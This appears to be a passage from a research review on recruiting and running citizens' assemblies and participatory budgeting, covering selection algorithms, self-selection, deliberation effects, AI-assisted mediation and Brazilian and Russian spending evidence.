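Here β<sub>0</sub> is the baseline chance that no general reason stops someone from volunteering, and each further β is the chance that nothing connected with a particular trait stops them. The researchers chose the values that best fitted the Climate Assembly UK pool together with 1,915 people from the European Social Survey, whose answers showed how common each trait was. They estimated the baseline at 8.8%. The most reluctant type of person in the pool had an estimated q of 0.78%, so each such volunteer represented about 128 people.

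They then simulated the whole lottery on an artificial population of 60 million. Selection by 1/q gave everyone close to an equal chance, while the Sortition Foundation's method at the time gave some people less than half of an equal chance and others as much as 1.3 times. The simulation assumed the estimates of q were correct, so it confirms that the method works if they are but provides little evidence that they are.

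### LEXIMIN

Organisers can also skip the estimation and rely on the quotas alone to correct for self-selection. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021, *Nature*) presents an algorithm for this, LEXIMIN, which needs only the pool of volunteers and the quotas. It finds the lottery that makes the lowest chance of selection for any volunteer as high as the quotas allow, then does the same for the second-lowest chance, and so on. In the two-group example, it would again give selection chances of 10% and 40%.

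Choosing a panel from a real pool is much harder, because the panel has to meet quotas on perhaps six traits at once, and even one valid panel is difficult to find. The Sortition Foundation's older algorithm, LEGACY, added people one at a time and avoided anyone who seemed likely to cause a quota violation later. It usually found a valid panel, but it did not control each volunteer's chance of selection. In one assembly with 312 volunteers for 35 seats, the average chance was 11.2%, but the volunteer with the lowest chance had at most 0.32%. The newer algorithm, LEXIMIN, raised that minimum to 6.7%. In nine of ten assemblies, LEGACY gave some volunteers almost no chance, typically those with several traits that were already too common in the pool.

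LEXIMIN starts from a short list of valid panels and works out the fairest lottery over that list. It then searches for another valid panel that would make the lottery fairer, adds it and repeats until none exists. Organisers then draw one panel at random, which they can do in public. For an assembly in Michigan, they turned the lottery into a list of 1,000 numbered panels and drew the winning panel's three digits from lottery machines. Volunteers could look up how many of the 1,000 panels they were on; someone on 47 of them had a 4.7% chance of being selected. This openness makes it hard for a sponsor to secretly choose a friendly panel.

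LEXIMIN equalises chances among the people who accepted the invitation, whereas the 1/q method aims to equalise chances among everyone who could have been invited. With LEXIMIN, only the quotas can correct for some people's reluctance to volunteer, so the choice of which traits have quotas matters a great deal.

### Combinations of traits

Quotas on single traits don't control how those traits combine. If a panel of 40 must have 20 women and 20 people under 45, then 20 younger men and 20 older women would satisfy both quotas, but the panel would have no younger women. Organisers can't add a quota for every combination, because six traits with three values each make 729 combinations, far more than there are seats, and often nobody knows how common each combination is in the population.

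It is less clear whether this happens much in practice. Flanigan and colleagues had no reason to believe that even LEGACY excluded groups defined by two traits. In the one assembly they examined closely, LEGACY and LEXIMIN represented such groups about equally well.

A larger test is less favourable to LEXIMIN. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) uses data from 86 real lotteries and reports that, because LEXIMIN's short list contains only a tiny fraction of all valid panels, some volunteers nearly always appear together and others never do. In the 39 lotteries where every algorithm could be compared, spreading the lottery over many more panels while keeping each volunteer's chance near LEXIMIN's target raised the number of distinct trait combinations on a panel by about 10%.

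They also removed the quotas for one trait at a time and checked whether panels were still balanced on it. For many traits, LEXIMIN could not produce a balanced panel, because none of the panels on its list was balanced. This matters for any trait that organisers forget or cannot measure.

Their own algorithm, MAXENTROPY, gives every panel that meets the quotas the same chance of being selected. Drawing 40 names from a hat again and again until a draw met all the quotas would do the same, but would take too long. MAXENTROPY finished in a reasonable time for 78 of the 86 lotteries. It treats volunteers less equally than LEXIMIN does, with the lowest chance of selection averaging 3.4%, compared with 8.0%. For a consultation meant to show what the public thinks, a more varied panel arguably justifies this inequality, since the volunteers are a small and unusual part of the public anyway.

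### Traits without a quota

A bigger weakness of all these methods is that they don't correct for self-selection within each group. Suppose half the people in group A and half in group B are enthusiastic about AI and accept three times as often as the others. In A, 6% of enthusiasts and 2% of the others accept, while in B the rates are 1.5% and 0.5%. The averages are still 4% and 1%, so the pool still has 200 people from A and 50 from B, but about three quarters of the people from each group are enthusiasts.

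The quotas still give each group 20 seats, but about 15 of each 20 go to enthusiasts, who therefore fill three quarters of the panel although they are half of the population. Among people who received a letter, each enthusiast had a 0.6% chance of a seat and everyone else had a 0.2% chance. The panel would still look balanced in the organisers' tables. Sending twice as many letters would double the pool, but enthusiasts would still fill three quarters of the seats. In Meng's formula for the error in volunteers' answers, quotas reduce the correlation ρ only to the extent that the quota traits explain who accepts.

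A threefold difference may be modest for a contested subject. The form for Climate Assembly UK asked how concerned people were about climate change. People who were "not at all concerned" should have had 6.5 of the 110 seats to match their share of the population, but only four were in the whole pool, too few for any algorithm to fill those seats. If they were as common among the 60,000 people reached as in the population, about one in 900 accepted, compared with one in 35 overall. This gap of about 25-fold is a very rough estimate because it rests on four people, but it is far too large to be due to chance. Flanigan and colleagues conclude that the organisers should have invited many more people. At that rate, the organisers would have needed to reach over 100,000 people to get seven such volunteers, all of whom would have had to serve.

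The obvious remedy is a quota on attitudes to AI. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) describes similar quotas on political opinion as usual, and gives the example of a 100-seat panel for Wisconsin with 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters. For a consultation on AI, the reply form could ask how people feel about AI, and a good random survey with the same question could supply the target. In the earlier example, this would reduce the enthusiasts from 30 seats to 20.

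### Misreporting

The drawback of attitude quotas is that people can lie. An organiser can check someone's age but not their opinion of AI.

In the example, if we ignore the quotas on A and B and reserve 20 seats for enthusiasts and 20 for everyone else, about 188 enthusiasts compete for 20 seats. Each has an 11% chance of selection, compared with 32% for each of the other 62 volunteers, so an enthusiast can triple their chance by claiming to have doubts. If 30 of them do so, they can expect to take six or seven of the seats meant for other people.

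The choice of algorithm can make this worse. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, explain that LEXIMIN raises the lowest chances without regard to how high the others go. Someone who guesses which scarce combination of traits the panel needs can report it and be certain of a seat. An algorithm that minimises the highest chance resists this well, but often leaves many honest volunteers with no chance at all. Baharav and Flanigan propose a compromise, Goldilocks, which in its basic form looks for the lottery with the smallest value of

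highest chance ÷ average chance + average chance ÷ lowest chance

The first term grows when anyone's chance of selection is too high, and the second grows when anyone's chance is too low. On data from real assemblies, Goldilocks came close to the best achievable result on both. Under certain assumptions about the pool, MAXENTROPY also keeps the gains from lying as small as possible.

These results make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that liars know the algorithm and the make-up of the pool. A larger pool can also weaken the incentive to lie, so sending more invitation letters helps here, even though it doesn't correct for self-selection on traits without a quota. But the algorithms only limit what a liar can gain, and can't detect an enthusiast who has taken a place meant for a sceptic.

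An attitude quota is probably still worth having when the subject is divisive. If 30 people lied about their views, the panel in the example would have 26 or 27 enthusiasts, which is too many but fewer than the 30 it would have had with no quota and everyone answering honestly.

### Dropout, alternates and support for members

Months often pass between the draw and the first meeting, and self-selection happens again when some members withdraw or don't turn up. In 22 Canadian and three US assemblies, Assos and colleagues found higher dropout rates among young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people in less permanent housing and those with the least education. The researchers think the likely causes are ordinary problems, such as illness, a change of shift or cancelled childcare, which people with less money find harder to get around.

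By then it is too late to recruit anyone new for a process that lasts several days, so organisers choose alternates in advance. Some draw a complete second panel under the same quotas and pay its members to attend the first day. Others add extra people to the original panel from groups in which they expect dropouts.

A duplicate panel is wasteful if some groups drop out more than others. If 5% of the members from group A and 20% of those from group B fail to appear, a panel of 20 from each shrinks to about 19 and 16, and the organisers need four alternates from B for every one from A. To account for such differences, Assos and colleagues' algorithm uses data from past assemblies to estimate each member's probability of dropping out. It then simulates many possible sets of absentees and picks the alternates who, on average, come closest to restoring the quotas. In tests on real assemblies,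 it kept panels more representative than existing methods did and needed fewer alternates.

Good alternates fill the quotas again but don't necessarily bring the experience that was lost. If a young tenant drops out because she is called in to work at the last minute, the young tenant who replaces her is likely to have steadier hours. Helping the first tenant attend would be better, which is the main argument for payment and childcare.

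There is little evidence that such support also brings in more volunteers. All three Belgian mini-publics covered travel, food and hotels, organised childcare and fetched people who could not come alone. None paid its members, and only about 3% of those invited accepted. The acceptance rate might have been even lower without the support, but there was no similar event without it to compare. The interviews also suggest that support has limits. Young parents told Jacquet that they wanted to spend the weekend with their children, which childcare doesn't solve. Self-employed people tended to describe work as a duty more than a financial necessity.

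Payment is common in deliberative polls, where about 20% of those invited take part. These polls differ from the Belgian events in many other ways, including how they calculate the participation rate, so it is unclear whether pay explains the difference. Money and childcare probably do more to keep willing people than to persuade unwilling ones.

### The "AI penalty"

Organisers have begun to consider using AI to run deliberations, for example to summarise arguments or moderate discussion, which could affect who accepts the invitation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, tested this in an experiment with 1,850 people in Germany in February 2025. Each person read descriptions of six deliberation tasks drawn at random from a list of twelve, with three randomly assigned to AI and three to humans. After each description, respondents rated their interest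 in taking part and how good they thought the process would be.

Interest was 0.30 points lower when AI did the task. The average rating was 3.95 with a standard deviation of 1.98, so the drop was about 0.15 standard deviations, which is fairly small. Quality ratings fell by a similar number of points. People were especially wary of AI for summarising and organising arguments, which researchers tend to consider its most promising uses, but they didn't mind it for fact-checking.

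The penalty varied widely with people's views of AI. It grew by 0.13 points for each additional point of perceived risk, so someone two points more worried than average would have a penalty of 0.56, nearly double the average. The penalty disappeared among people who saw large benefits or little risk. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this a new deliberative divide. It doesn't follow differences in education or income, so the usual quotas would not correct it.

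This would be a minor problem in most consultations. A panel on bus routes with slightly too many AI enthusiasts would probably still give sensible advice. But in a consultation on AI deployment, the trait that keeps people away is closely related to the opinion the organisers want to measure. An invitation that mentions AI moderation would tilt the pool towards people who already like AI, much as in the worked example.

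The size of the effect in real recruitment is uncertain, because the experiment measured only stated interest and took place in one country. Income, education and having young children made no clear difference to people's answers, but they may well matter when taking part means giving up a weekend. The respondents also belonged to a survey company's online panel, as do many of the people AI companies have consulted, and may be more comfortable with technology than people who would never join one. Attitudes could have moved in either direction since early 2025.

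Experience with AI mediation may soften the objection. In another study that Jungherr and Rauchfleisch cite, people who had used it were more satisfied with it than with human mediators. But those people had already agreed to take part, and people deciding whether to answer an invitation usually haven't used it. Organisers who want AI assistance in a consultation about AI could offer human facilitation as an alternative and say so in the invitation. They could also ask about attitudes to AI on the reply form and compare volunteers' answers with a random survey before drawing the panel, while there is still time to send more invitations.

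## How questions are set, discussed and put to a vote

Even a perfectly representative panel can only answer the question it is given. After recruitment, the sponsor or its contractor usually does most of the work of wording that question, writing the briefing, choosing the experts, running the discussions and deciding how to count the votes. A sponsor that wants a particular answer can push towards it at any of these steps.

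### Setting the question

A council considering AI to sort housing applications could ask a panel whether to use the software at all, or only which safeguards to attach. If it asks only about safeguards, members who oppose the whole idea can do little except recommend very strict ones, and their report will read as conditional approval. Narrow questions aren't always manipulative, since a panel with four days is more likely to produce usable recommendations on appeals procedures than on the future of work, and the council may have no power over anything broader. But the limits can themselves be disputed, as happened with the scope of the assembly in Snohomish, Washington.

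A question can also condense an issue so much that the meaning of the answer is unclear. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (Pournaras, 2025) gives the example of Greece's 2015 bailout referendum. Voters said no, and Greeks still argue about whether that meant leaving the euro or sending the government back to negotiate.

In participatory budgeting, residents propose ideas, but officials decide which ones reach the ballot. In Aarau, a Swiss city that ran its first participatory budget in 2023, residents proposed more than 160 ideas and 33 went to a vote. Some vetting is necessary, since a vote for a footbridge on land the city doesn't own would be wasted. But vetting also makes it easy for officials to quietly drop an awkward idea, and residents can't tell whether that has happened unless the city publishes a reason for each rejection.

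### Briefings, experts and moderators

Most members of a mini-public know little about the subject at first, so it matters a lot who writes the briefing and picks the speakers. In Irish citizens' assemblies, a chair designs the programme with help from an expert advisory group. Organisers of deliberative polls try to treat the arguments for and against each proposal equally. This is difficult, because giving each side two pages can make a weak case look as good as a strong one. Each small group in a deliberative poll also writes questions for a panel of experts, but the organisers choose the experts, and when there are dozens of groups, someone has to choose which questions get answered.

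Moderators of these polls have very little freedom. Under the rules summarised in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026), they may not express opinions, ask for a show of hands, add outside information, correct false statements or push the group towards agreement. Facilitators in a citizens' assembly have to intervene more, because their group must produce a text.

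Gelauff and colleagues built software that applies the same rules without a human moderator, and more than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025. Groups of about 8 to 15 people talk by video. Speakers wait in a visible queue, and the software limits how long each person can speak at a time, privately prompts quiet participants and shows arguments from a list that the organisers have vetted. The prompts can suggest a listed argument that the group has neglected.

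This kind of neutrality gives more power to whoever prepares the material. A false claim goes uncorrected unless the briefing or another participant contradicts it. Participants can raise an argument that isn't on the organisers' list, but nothing prompts them to.

The absence of a human moderator seems to matter less. In a Finnish experiment that Gelauff and colleagues cite, researchers randomly assigned people to meet in person with a moderator, by ordinary video call with a moderator, or on the automated platform. Opinions shifted in similar ways in all three groups. The platform's designers concede that they haven't managed to reproduce what happens over coffee and shared meals, which may matter more for trust than for opinions on policy.

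### Who speaks most

An equal number of seats doesn't guarantee equal speaking time. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, put 470 people into 94 groups of five and asked each group to agree on a rule for redistributing money its members would earn. They randomly varied the number of women in the group and whether it decided by majority or unanimously. In most of the mixed-gender conditions, women spoke less than 75% as much as men. Members who spoke more were also more likely to be named most influential by the others.

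The size of the gap depended on the voting rule. Under majority rule, women spoke much less than men if there were only one or two of them, and the gap largely closed when there were four. Under unanimity, one or two women spoke about as much as the men, but women in groups with three or four spoke less. The voting rule can therefore affect a discussion before anyone votes. These groups had no moderator and all the participants were white, so the exact pattern may not hold in a facilitated assembly.

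Evidence that advantaged participants dominate is weaker in a moderated setting. *Do the More Advantaged Dominate Deliberation?* (Kim, 2025) analysed transcripts from an online deliberative poll of 664 young Americans, held on the automated platform. Socially advantaged participants (men, white people and the better educated) spoke in ways closer to traditional standards of deliberation, such as giving reasons and using formal language. But their opinions did not necessarily sway less advantaged participants. Most participants were students, so differences in education were smaller than a civic lottery would produce.

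### Recommendations, surveys and ballots

Some citizens' assemblies pass a recommendation only with a supermajority, such as 75% or 80%. In a panel of 40 that includes 20 AI enthusiasts, a 75% threshold means that a recommendation all the enthusiasts favour still needs at least ten votes from the other members. If it passes, the sponsor has more reason to think the wider public could accept it.

But a supermajority rule also favours whatever will happen if the panel recommends nothing, because 11 of the 40 members can block any proposal. If a company will release a product unless the panel objects, a high threshold for objecting helps the company. The threshold also encourages vague wording, since 30 people are more likely to support "appropriate human oversight" than a rule about who must sign off on what.

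A deliberative poll avoids these problems by not asking for a joint text. To separate the effect of the event from other changes, a control group that takes no part also answers both surveys. The effect is then

(participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

If support for a proposal rises from 40% to 55% among participants and from 40% to 44% among controls, the estimated effect of taking part is 11 percentage points. Subtracting the controls' change matters because people also change their answers for other reasons, such as the news or thinking about the first survey. But the organisers write every option on the survey, so participants can't recommend something the organisers didn't think of.

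People can vote in participatory budgeting without any discussion, and how the city counts the votes heavily affects which of the vetted projects win.

### Does discussion change opinions?

Deliberation changes participants' views, at least in the short run. The best-known American case is America in One Room, a deliberative poll held in 2019 with 523 participants and a control group of 844, according to *How Polarized is America . . . Really?*, a set of slides by the organisers, Dennis, Fishkin and colleagues. After a long weekend discussing immigration, health care and three other subjects, Democrats and Republicans had both moderated their views on most issues. Democrats' positive feelings towards Republicans rose by 13 points and Republicans' feelings towards Democrats by 14, according to *America in One Room* by NORC, the research organisation that recruited the participants.

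How long this lasts is less clear. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed both groups again about a year later and found significant differences in voting intentions (*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*). But PolicyEd (2022), in its teaching material, assumes that participants ultimately went back to their old views. If the effects fade, that is a bigger problem for a sponsor that hopes to build lasting public acceptance than for one that wants advice now.

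A change in the average could also mean that everyone drifted in the same direction without much thought. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, tested this by looking at whether people changed places relative to each other. They used Kendall's τ (tau), which compares every pair of participants. Ignoring ties, it is

τ = (pairs in the same order before and after − pairs in reversed order) ÷ all pairs

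τ measures how far people keep the same order, from least to most favourable, when their views change. If everyone becomes two points more favourable, τ stays at 1. If some sceptics become more favourable than some supporters, it falls. In two online polls that Meta sponsored, with 6,342 and 1,529 participants, τ was lower among participants than in the control group on 97% and 93% of the questions, respectively. Participants' views sometimes converged and sometimes spread out, while the control group's views consistently converged.

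This is fairly good evidence that the events made people reconsider, because the researchers assigned people to the two groups at random. It is weaker evidence about the effect of discussion itself, because the control group received no briefing and heard no experts, so reading and listening could account for some of the difference.

### Can discussion offset a skewed panel?

Hearing the other side may not bring a panel with too many enthusiasts to a balanced view. In the earlier example of a lottery without an attitude quota, enthusiasts about AI are half the population but hold 30 of 40 seats. If they start at 8 on a ten-point scale of support for some proposal and everyone else starts at 4, the population's average is 6 and the panel's is 7. If discussion then pulls every member halfway towards the panel's average, enthusiasts end at 7.5 and the others at 5.5. The members now disagree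 less, but their average is still 7.

Discussion would remove the bias only if people's starting views no longer predicted their final ones, which would mean a τ close to zero. A τ somewhat lower than the control group's is a much weaker result.

Discussion could make the skew worse. Goyal and colleagues also studied 116 small-group discussions from the poll of young Americans that Kim analysed. The more support members expressed for a proposal, the further the group's opinion moved in its favour, even among people who hadn't spoken on the subject. The link was stronger when speakers justified their views, but not when they brought up new points. These are correlations, but if they reflect real influence, a side with three quarters of the seats has an advantage. Goyal and colleagues cite research which found that members of like-minded groups become more extreme by talking to one another.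 A review of 80 papers on deliberation in general found a roughly even split between increases and decreases in polarization.

Balanced briefings and expert panels should help when a group of citizens lacks one side's arguments more than it lacks that side's supporters. Nobody seems to have tested this by deliberately skewing the membership of some groups and comparing their conclusions with those of balanced ones. Until someone does, it is safer to assume that discussion won't correct for unrepresentative recruitment.

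Deliberative polls have one advantage here, because they record each member's answers. In the example, organisers could count each non-enthusiast three times, which would lower the final average from 7 to 6.5 and remove half the error. The other half would remain because everyone spent the event in a group dominated by enthusiasts. Organisers can't reweight a jointly written text. A supermajority rule doesn't help much either, since 30 enthusiasts out of 40 members can reach 75% on their own.

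### Counting rules

Most cities fund the project with the most votes, then the next, and so on until the money runs out. Suppose a city has 100,000 to spend on projects that cost 25,000 each, and 100 people vote. If the 60 voters in the north all support the same four northern projects and the 40 in the south all support the same four southern ones, the northern projects use up the whole budget and no southern project is funded.

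The Method of Equal Shares divides the money among the voters first. As *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares* sets out, the count then goes as follows:

1. Give every voter an equal share of the budget, here 1,000.
2. Drop any project whose supporters can't afford it with the money they have left.
3. Fund the most popular remaining project and split its cost as equally as possible among its supporters. Voters who have run out of money no longer count towards a project's popularity, and those who can't pay a full share count as a fraction.
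4. Repeat until no project is affordable.

The northern voters have 60,000 between them, which buys two projects and leaves 10,000. The southern voters have 40,000, which buys one and leaves 15,000. The city has now spent 75,000, and neither group can afford another project.

It therefore needs a completion rule for the last 25,000. *Evaluation of Project Performance in Participatory Budgeting* (2023) describes one that the Polish municipality of Wieliczka used. The count is repeated with slightly more imaginary money per voter each time, until no further project fits the real budget or the winning projects cost more than that budget. If they cost more, the previous result stands. In the example, nothing changes until each voter has 1,250. Then both districts can afford one more project and the total jumps to 125,000. This is over budget, so the previous result stands and the 25,000 stays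 unspent. If the city then spends it on the most popular remaining project, the north gets a third project.

| Counting rule | North (60 voters) | South (40 voters) |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular first | 4 projects | 0 projects |
| Equal Shares before completion | 2 projects | 1 project |
| Equal Shares, remainder to the most popular | 3 projects | 1 project |
| Equal Shares, remainder to the south | 2 projects | 2 projects |

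The north has 60% of the voters, so half the money is closer to its proportional share than three quarters would be. The difference between the two, a quarter of the budget, depends on a technical rule that few voters will read.

Wieliczka was the first place to use Equal Shares, in April 2023, for a budget of one million złoty (about 220,000 euros). In *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023*, Flis, Faliszewski and colleagues (2023) report that 6,586 people voted and 30 of 64 projects won. Of the voters, 18% got none of the projects they had voted for. Under the usual rule, 28% would have got none, and the southern part of the municipality would have received nothing. Some of the analysts helped design the method, but the comparison is a simple recount of the same ballots.

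The recount also shows a drawback of the method. Four projects that would have won under the usual rule lost, with an average of about 363 votes each, while the 11 projects that replaced them averaged about 219. The town had to explain to supporters of a 100,000-złoty nature path that the path lost because many of them had already spent their shares on other winning projects.

Aarau used Equal Shares two months later to distribute 50,000 francs. Each voter spread ten points over at least three projects. Equal Shares funded 17 projects, while the usual rule would have funded seven, and every district got something, according to *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023). The usual rule would have funded only city-wide projects and ones in the central district, according to *Aarau Stadtidee 2023*. Pournaras, who helped to study the vote, reports that even voters whose projects lost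 tended to find Equal Shares fairer. But only 808 of about 1,700 voters answered the survey after the vote.

*An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (Nelissen, 2023) recounted 35 votes and found that Equal Shares did better on every measure of fairness but slightly reduced total satisfaction. Such recounts assume that people would have voted the same way under a different rule.

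Equal Shares doesn't make up for low turnout, because it divides the money among voters rather than residents. In Boston's vote, it would have given Jamaica Plain about 6.5 times as much spending power per resident as Roxbury, where turnout was much lower. Its results also depend on officials' cost estimates. If officials had priced the southern projects in the example at 45,000 each, the southern voters could not have afforded any of them in the first count.

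### AI agents that deliberate for people

Developers have begun to hand parts of this process to AI. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which drafts statements that a divided group might accept. People write down their opinions, and a language model produces many candidate statements. Another model predicts how each person would rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner. People then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it. In experiments, participants endorsed the results more than statements by human mediators. The system weighted majority and minority views in proportion at first, but gave minorities extra weight after the criticism. Some people would welcome that, but participants can't see this weighting, which in effect sets how their views are counted.

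In a Google DeepMind study from November 2026, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues asked 746 Americans to try three ways of dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities. In one, the participant joined the discussion directly. In another, an AI agent interviewed the participant and then spoke for them in the discussion. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget alone.

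Participants preferred to take part themselves, rating direct discussion 7.6 out of 10, the agent 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. Agents closed 68% of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion on a separate satisfaction questionnaire, versus a little under 60% on the direct comparison. For perceived fairness, they closed 82% of the gap, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

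However, "direct discussion" meant one person talking with four AI agents, so the study didn't test agents against a conversation among people. When asked to imagine that comparison, participants split evenly. They came from an online survey platform, and those who already used AI more were happier with all three processes. The organisers also framed the questions tightly. On biological research, for instance, the priorities were accountability, freedom, innovation and restrictions, with freedom described as research "without tight restrictions and red tape". The shares had to add up to 100%, so nobody could propose a fifth priority or a smaller budget.

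The study's most important finding for anyone designing such a system comes from a separate experiment with simulated people, in 5,947 discussions. The researchers measured an agent's influence by how closely the group's final budget matched the one its simulated person wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (the sum of the differences on the four priorities, in percentage points)

Agents instructed to write longer messages or to be less cooperative had more influence. In a repeat with 6,000 discussions, having an agent in the discussion raised similarity by 6.2 points, compared with the budget of a group in which that person had no agent. Each additional ten words per message added 0.36 points, and each step down a ten-point scale of cooperativeness added 0.34. If these effects are steady across the range, going from 5 words to 100 would add about 3.4 points and going from most to least cooperative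 about 3.1, each roughly half the effect of having an agent at all.

Participants who learned this would have good reason to ask for a long-winded and stubborn agent, and those who didn't would lose influence to them. Karpowitz and colleagues found a similar link between talking and perceived influence among humans, but anyone can change an agent's manner with a one-sentence instruction. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each agent a fixed number of turns, but they haven't tested this. A limit on words would address the problem more directly.

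Replacing the public with simulated citizens works much less well than using agents like these, which had interviewed the people they spoke for. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, built agents from the survey records of 498 people connected with a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on two nuclear reactors. The agents reproduced neither the real panel's starting opinions nor the way those opinions changed. In related tests with invented personas, between 35% and 50% of agents changed sides during a debate. With five of the six AI models, however, groups reached nearly the same overall positions when no agent could see what the others had written, so the exchange of arguments seems to have had little effect. The agents produced varied arguments on both sides, so an organiser could reasonably use them to look for gaps in a briefing before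 the real panel meets.

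## What participatory budgeting has changed in public spending

The effect on decisions is easier to measure for participatory budgeting than for most other consultations, because public accounts show what a city spent before and after adopting it and what other cities spent in the same years. The fullest evidence comes from Brazil, where mayors could adopt or drop the process at will and more than 200 municipalities tried it at different times.

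### Sewers and infant deaths in Brazil

Gonçalves (2013), in *The Effects of Participatory Budgeting on Municipal Expenditures and Infant Mortality*, followed 3,650 areas, most of them single municipalities, from 1990 to 2004. Of these, 228 used participatory budgeting for at least one four-year term. The basic comparison is

y = area effect + year effect + β × PB + controls

where y is an outcome, such as the share of the budget that goes to health and sanitation, and PB is normally 1 in years when the area used the process and 0 in other years. The area effect removes lasting differences between places, and the year effect removes nationwide changes. The controls are the mayor's party, the size of the budget and a separate trend for each state. β then shows how much more an area's spending changed when it adopted the process than spending elsewhere changed at the same time.

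By this measure, adopters raised the share for health and sanitation by 3.3 percentage points, from a national average of about 11% in 1990. Total spending per person stayed the same, so the increase came out of other items. The share for housing and urban works fell by 1.5 points, education and culture by 1.2, and administration by 1.0. Infant mortality fell by about 2 deaths per 1,000 infants, roughly 9% of its 1990 level.

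Residents plausibly demanded sanitation, since fewer than one Brazilian household in five had a public sewer connection at the time and waterborne disease killed many infants. In Porto Alegre, participants ranked sanitation among their top three priorities every year from 1992 to 1999. But spending matched votes less closely than this suggests. Municipal accounts usually count street paving, another favourite, as health and sanitation, because towns tend to pave a street when they lay pipes under it. Housing came first in Porto Alegre in five of 13 years, yet cities that adopted participatory budgeting, as a group, cut the share of spending on housing and urban works. Most other cities didn't publish their residents' priorities systematically.

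The fall in mortality is also too large for the extra spending to explain. Gonçalves estimates that moving an entire budget into health and sanitation would be associated with about 5 fewer deaths per 1,000 infants, or 16 fewer where participatory budgeting was in use. A shift of 3.3 percentage points should therefore prevent between 0.2 and 0.5 deaths per 1,000, whereas the estimated fall was 2. Gonçalves argues that adopters also got more out of each real they spent because residents monitored the public works. But other reforms by the same mayors could produce the same pattern.

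Touchton and Wampler (2014), in *Improving Social Well-Being Through New Democratic Institutions*, found effects in the same direction. They studied 253 cities with at least 100,000 residents from 1989 to 2008, and matched city-years with participatory budgeting to similar city-years without it, which gave about 1,100 pairs. Cities with participatory budgeting spent 6% more per person on health and sanitation, and their infant mortality was 11% lower. After eight or more years, their spending was 23% higher than in cities without it.

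An earlier study of similar data, *Voice, Votes, and Resources* (Boulding and Wampler, 2010), was less encouraging. It found that among Brazil's 220 largest cities, those that adopted participatory budgeting spent a slightly higher share of their budgets on health and education, but it found little evidence that this improved people's lives. Its data stopped in 2000, when few programmes had run for long, so the two studies' results may be compatible.

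### Would these cities have done it anyway?

In 1991, cities that adopted participatory budgeting were already richer, more urban and better educated than the rest, and the share of their households with a sewer connection was about 20 percentage points higher. The area effect accounts for such gaps only if they stay constant, and a richer city might also have been improving faster. Gonçalves therefore repeated the analysis with stricter comparisons.

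| Comparison | Change in health and sanitation share | Change in infant deaths per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,650 areas | +3.3 points | −2 |
| All areas, with separate trends for richer and poorer ones | +3.1 points | −2 |
| Adopters and non-adopters with similar incomes | +2.0 points | −1 |
| Adopters and non-adopters with similar education | +1.9 points | −1 |
| The 228 adopters only | +1.2 points | −1 |

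The last row compares areas that had already adopted the process with areas that would adopt it later or had dropped it. This comparison is probably the most believable, because it leaves out places that never wanted the process. The spending effect remains but is nearly two thirds smaller. The mortality effect is half as large, and in the last three rows it is significant only at the 10% level, which is weak evidence.

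Even the result in the last row could be due to something else that changed when participatory budgeting was adopted. A town usually adopts it just after electing a reforming mayor, who might have built sewers without any assemblies. The most obvious alternative explanation is the Workers' Party, which invented the process and governed about half of the municipalities that used it from the mid-1990s. Both studies control for the mayor's party, and Touchton and Wampler also estimate infant mortality with and without the party and the process. Their estimates are 29 per 1,000 births in cities with neither, 27 with the party alone, 26 with the process alone and 23 with both.

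This reply is reasonable but doesn't fully answer the objection. Only 78 of the 186 municipalities with Workers' Party mayors used participatory budgeting in 2001–04. Gonçalves explains that the others typically had fragile finances or had to govern in coalition, so comparing the two groups partly means comparing mayors in strong positions with mayors in weak ones.

The effects grow over time, as they should if the reform works, but this may also reflect which cities kept the process. *Why has Participatory Budgeting Declined in Brazil?* reports that municipalities were more likely to keep it if they had larger budgets per person and spent a larger share on investment. The long-running programmes were therefore disproportionately in cities that could afford to deliver projects.

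The timing also makes it harder to argue that participatory budgeting saved lives by redirecting money, since spending should then have changed first. In Touchton and Wampler's data, cities in their first four years of participatory budgeting already had lower infant mortality than cities that never adopted it, but they did not yet spend significantly more on health and sanitation.

### Random assignment and compulsory adoption

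Random assignment avoids the problem of self-selected cities. *Does Participatory Budgeting Improve Decentralized Public Service Delivery?* (2014) reports an experiment in 109 rural settlements in three Russian regions, where a new law required public hearings on every local budget. Beuermann and Amelina randomly chose 22 settlements for six training sessions on participatory budgeting and another 22 for the same training plus a year of help from two full-time consultants, while the remaining 65 received neither.

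A year later, training alone had made no difference. Settlements without consultants held the hearings the law required, and their residents had no more influence than before. Settlements with consultants ran the full process, and both participation and local tax revenue rose. But across the three regions, there was no significant effect on how settlements spent their money or on whether officials' priorities matched residents'.

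The average combines very different regional results. In Penza, where settlements had governed themselves for ten years, spending on residents' top priorities rose by $29.80 per person, or 177%, compared with the control group. In the other two regions, settlements had gained their powers only that year and were still learning how to run a budget. Local tax revenue in Penza rose by $37.34 per person, more than the extra priority spending, so residents may have largely paid for that spending themselves. In Brazil, by contrast, total spending stayed the same but was divided differently.

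The Penza result is the strongest evidence that the process can cause a change in spending, but it comes from one of three regions and from only some of the 22 settlements that received full support. It also can't separate the effect of the process from that of the consultants, who might have improved a small administration whatever their task.

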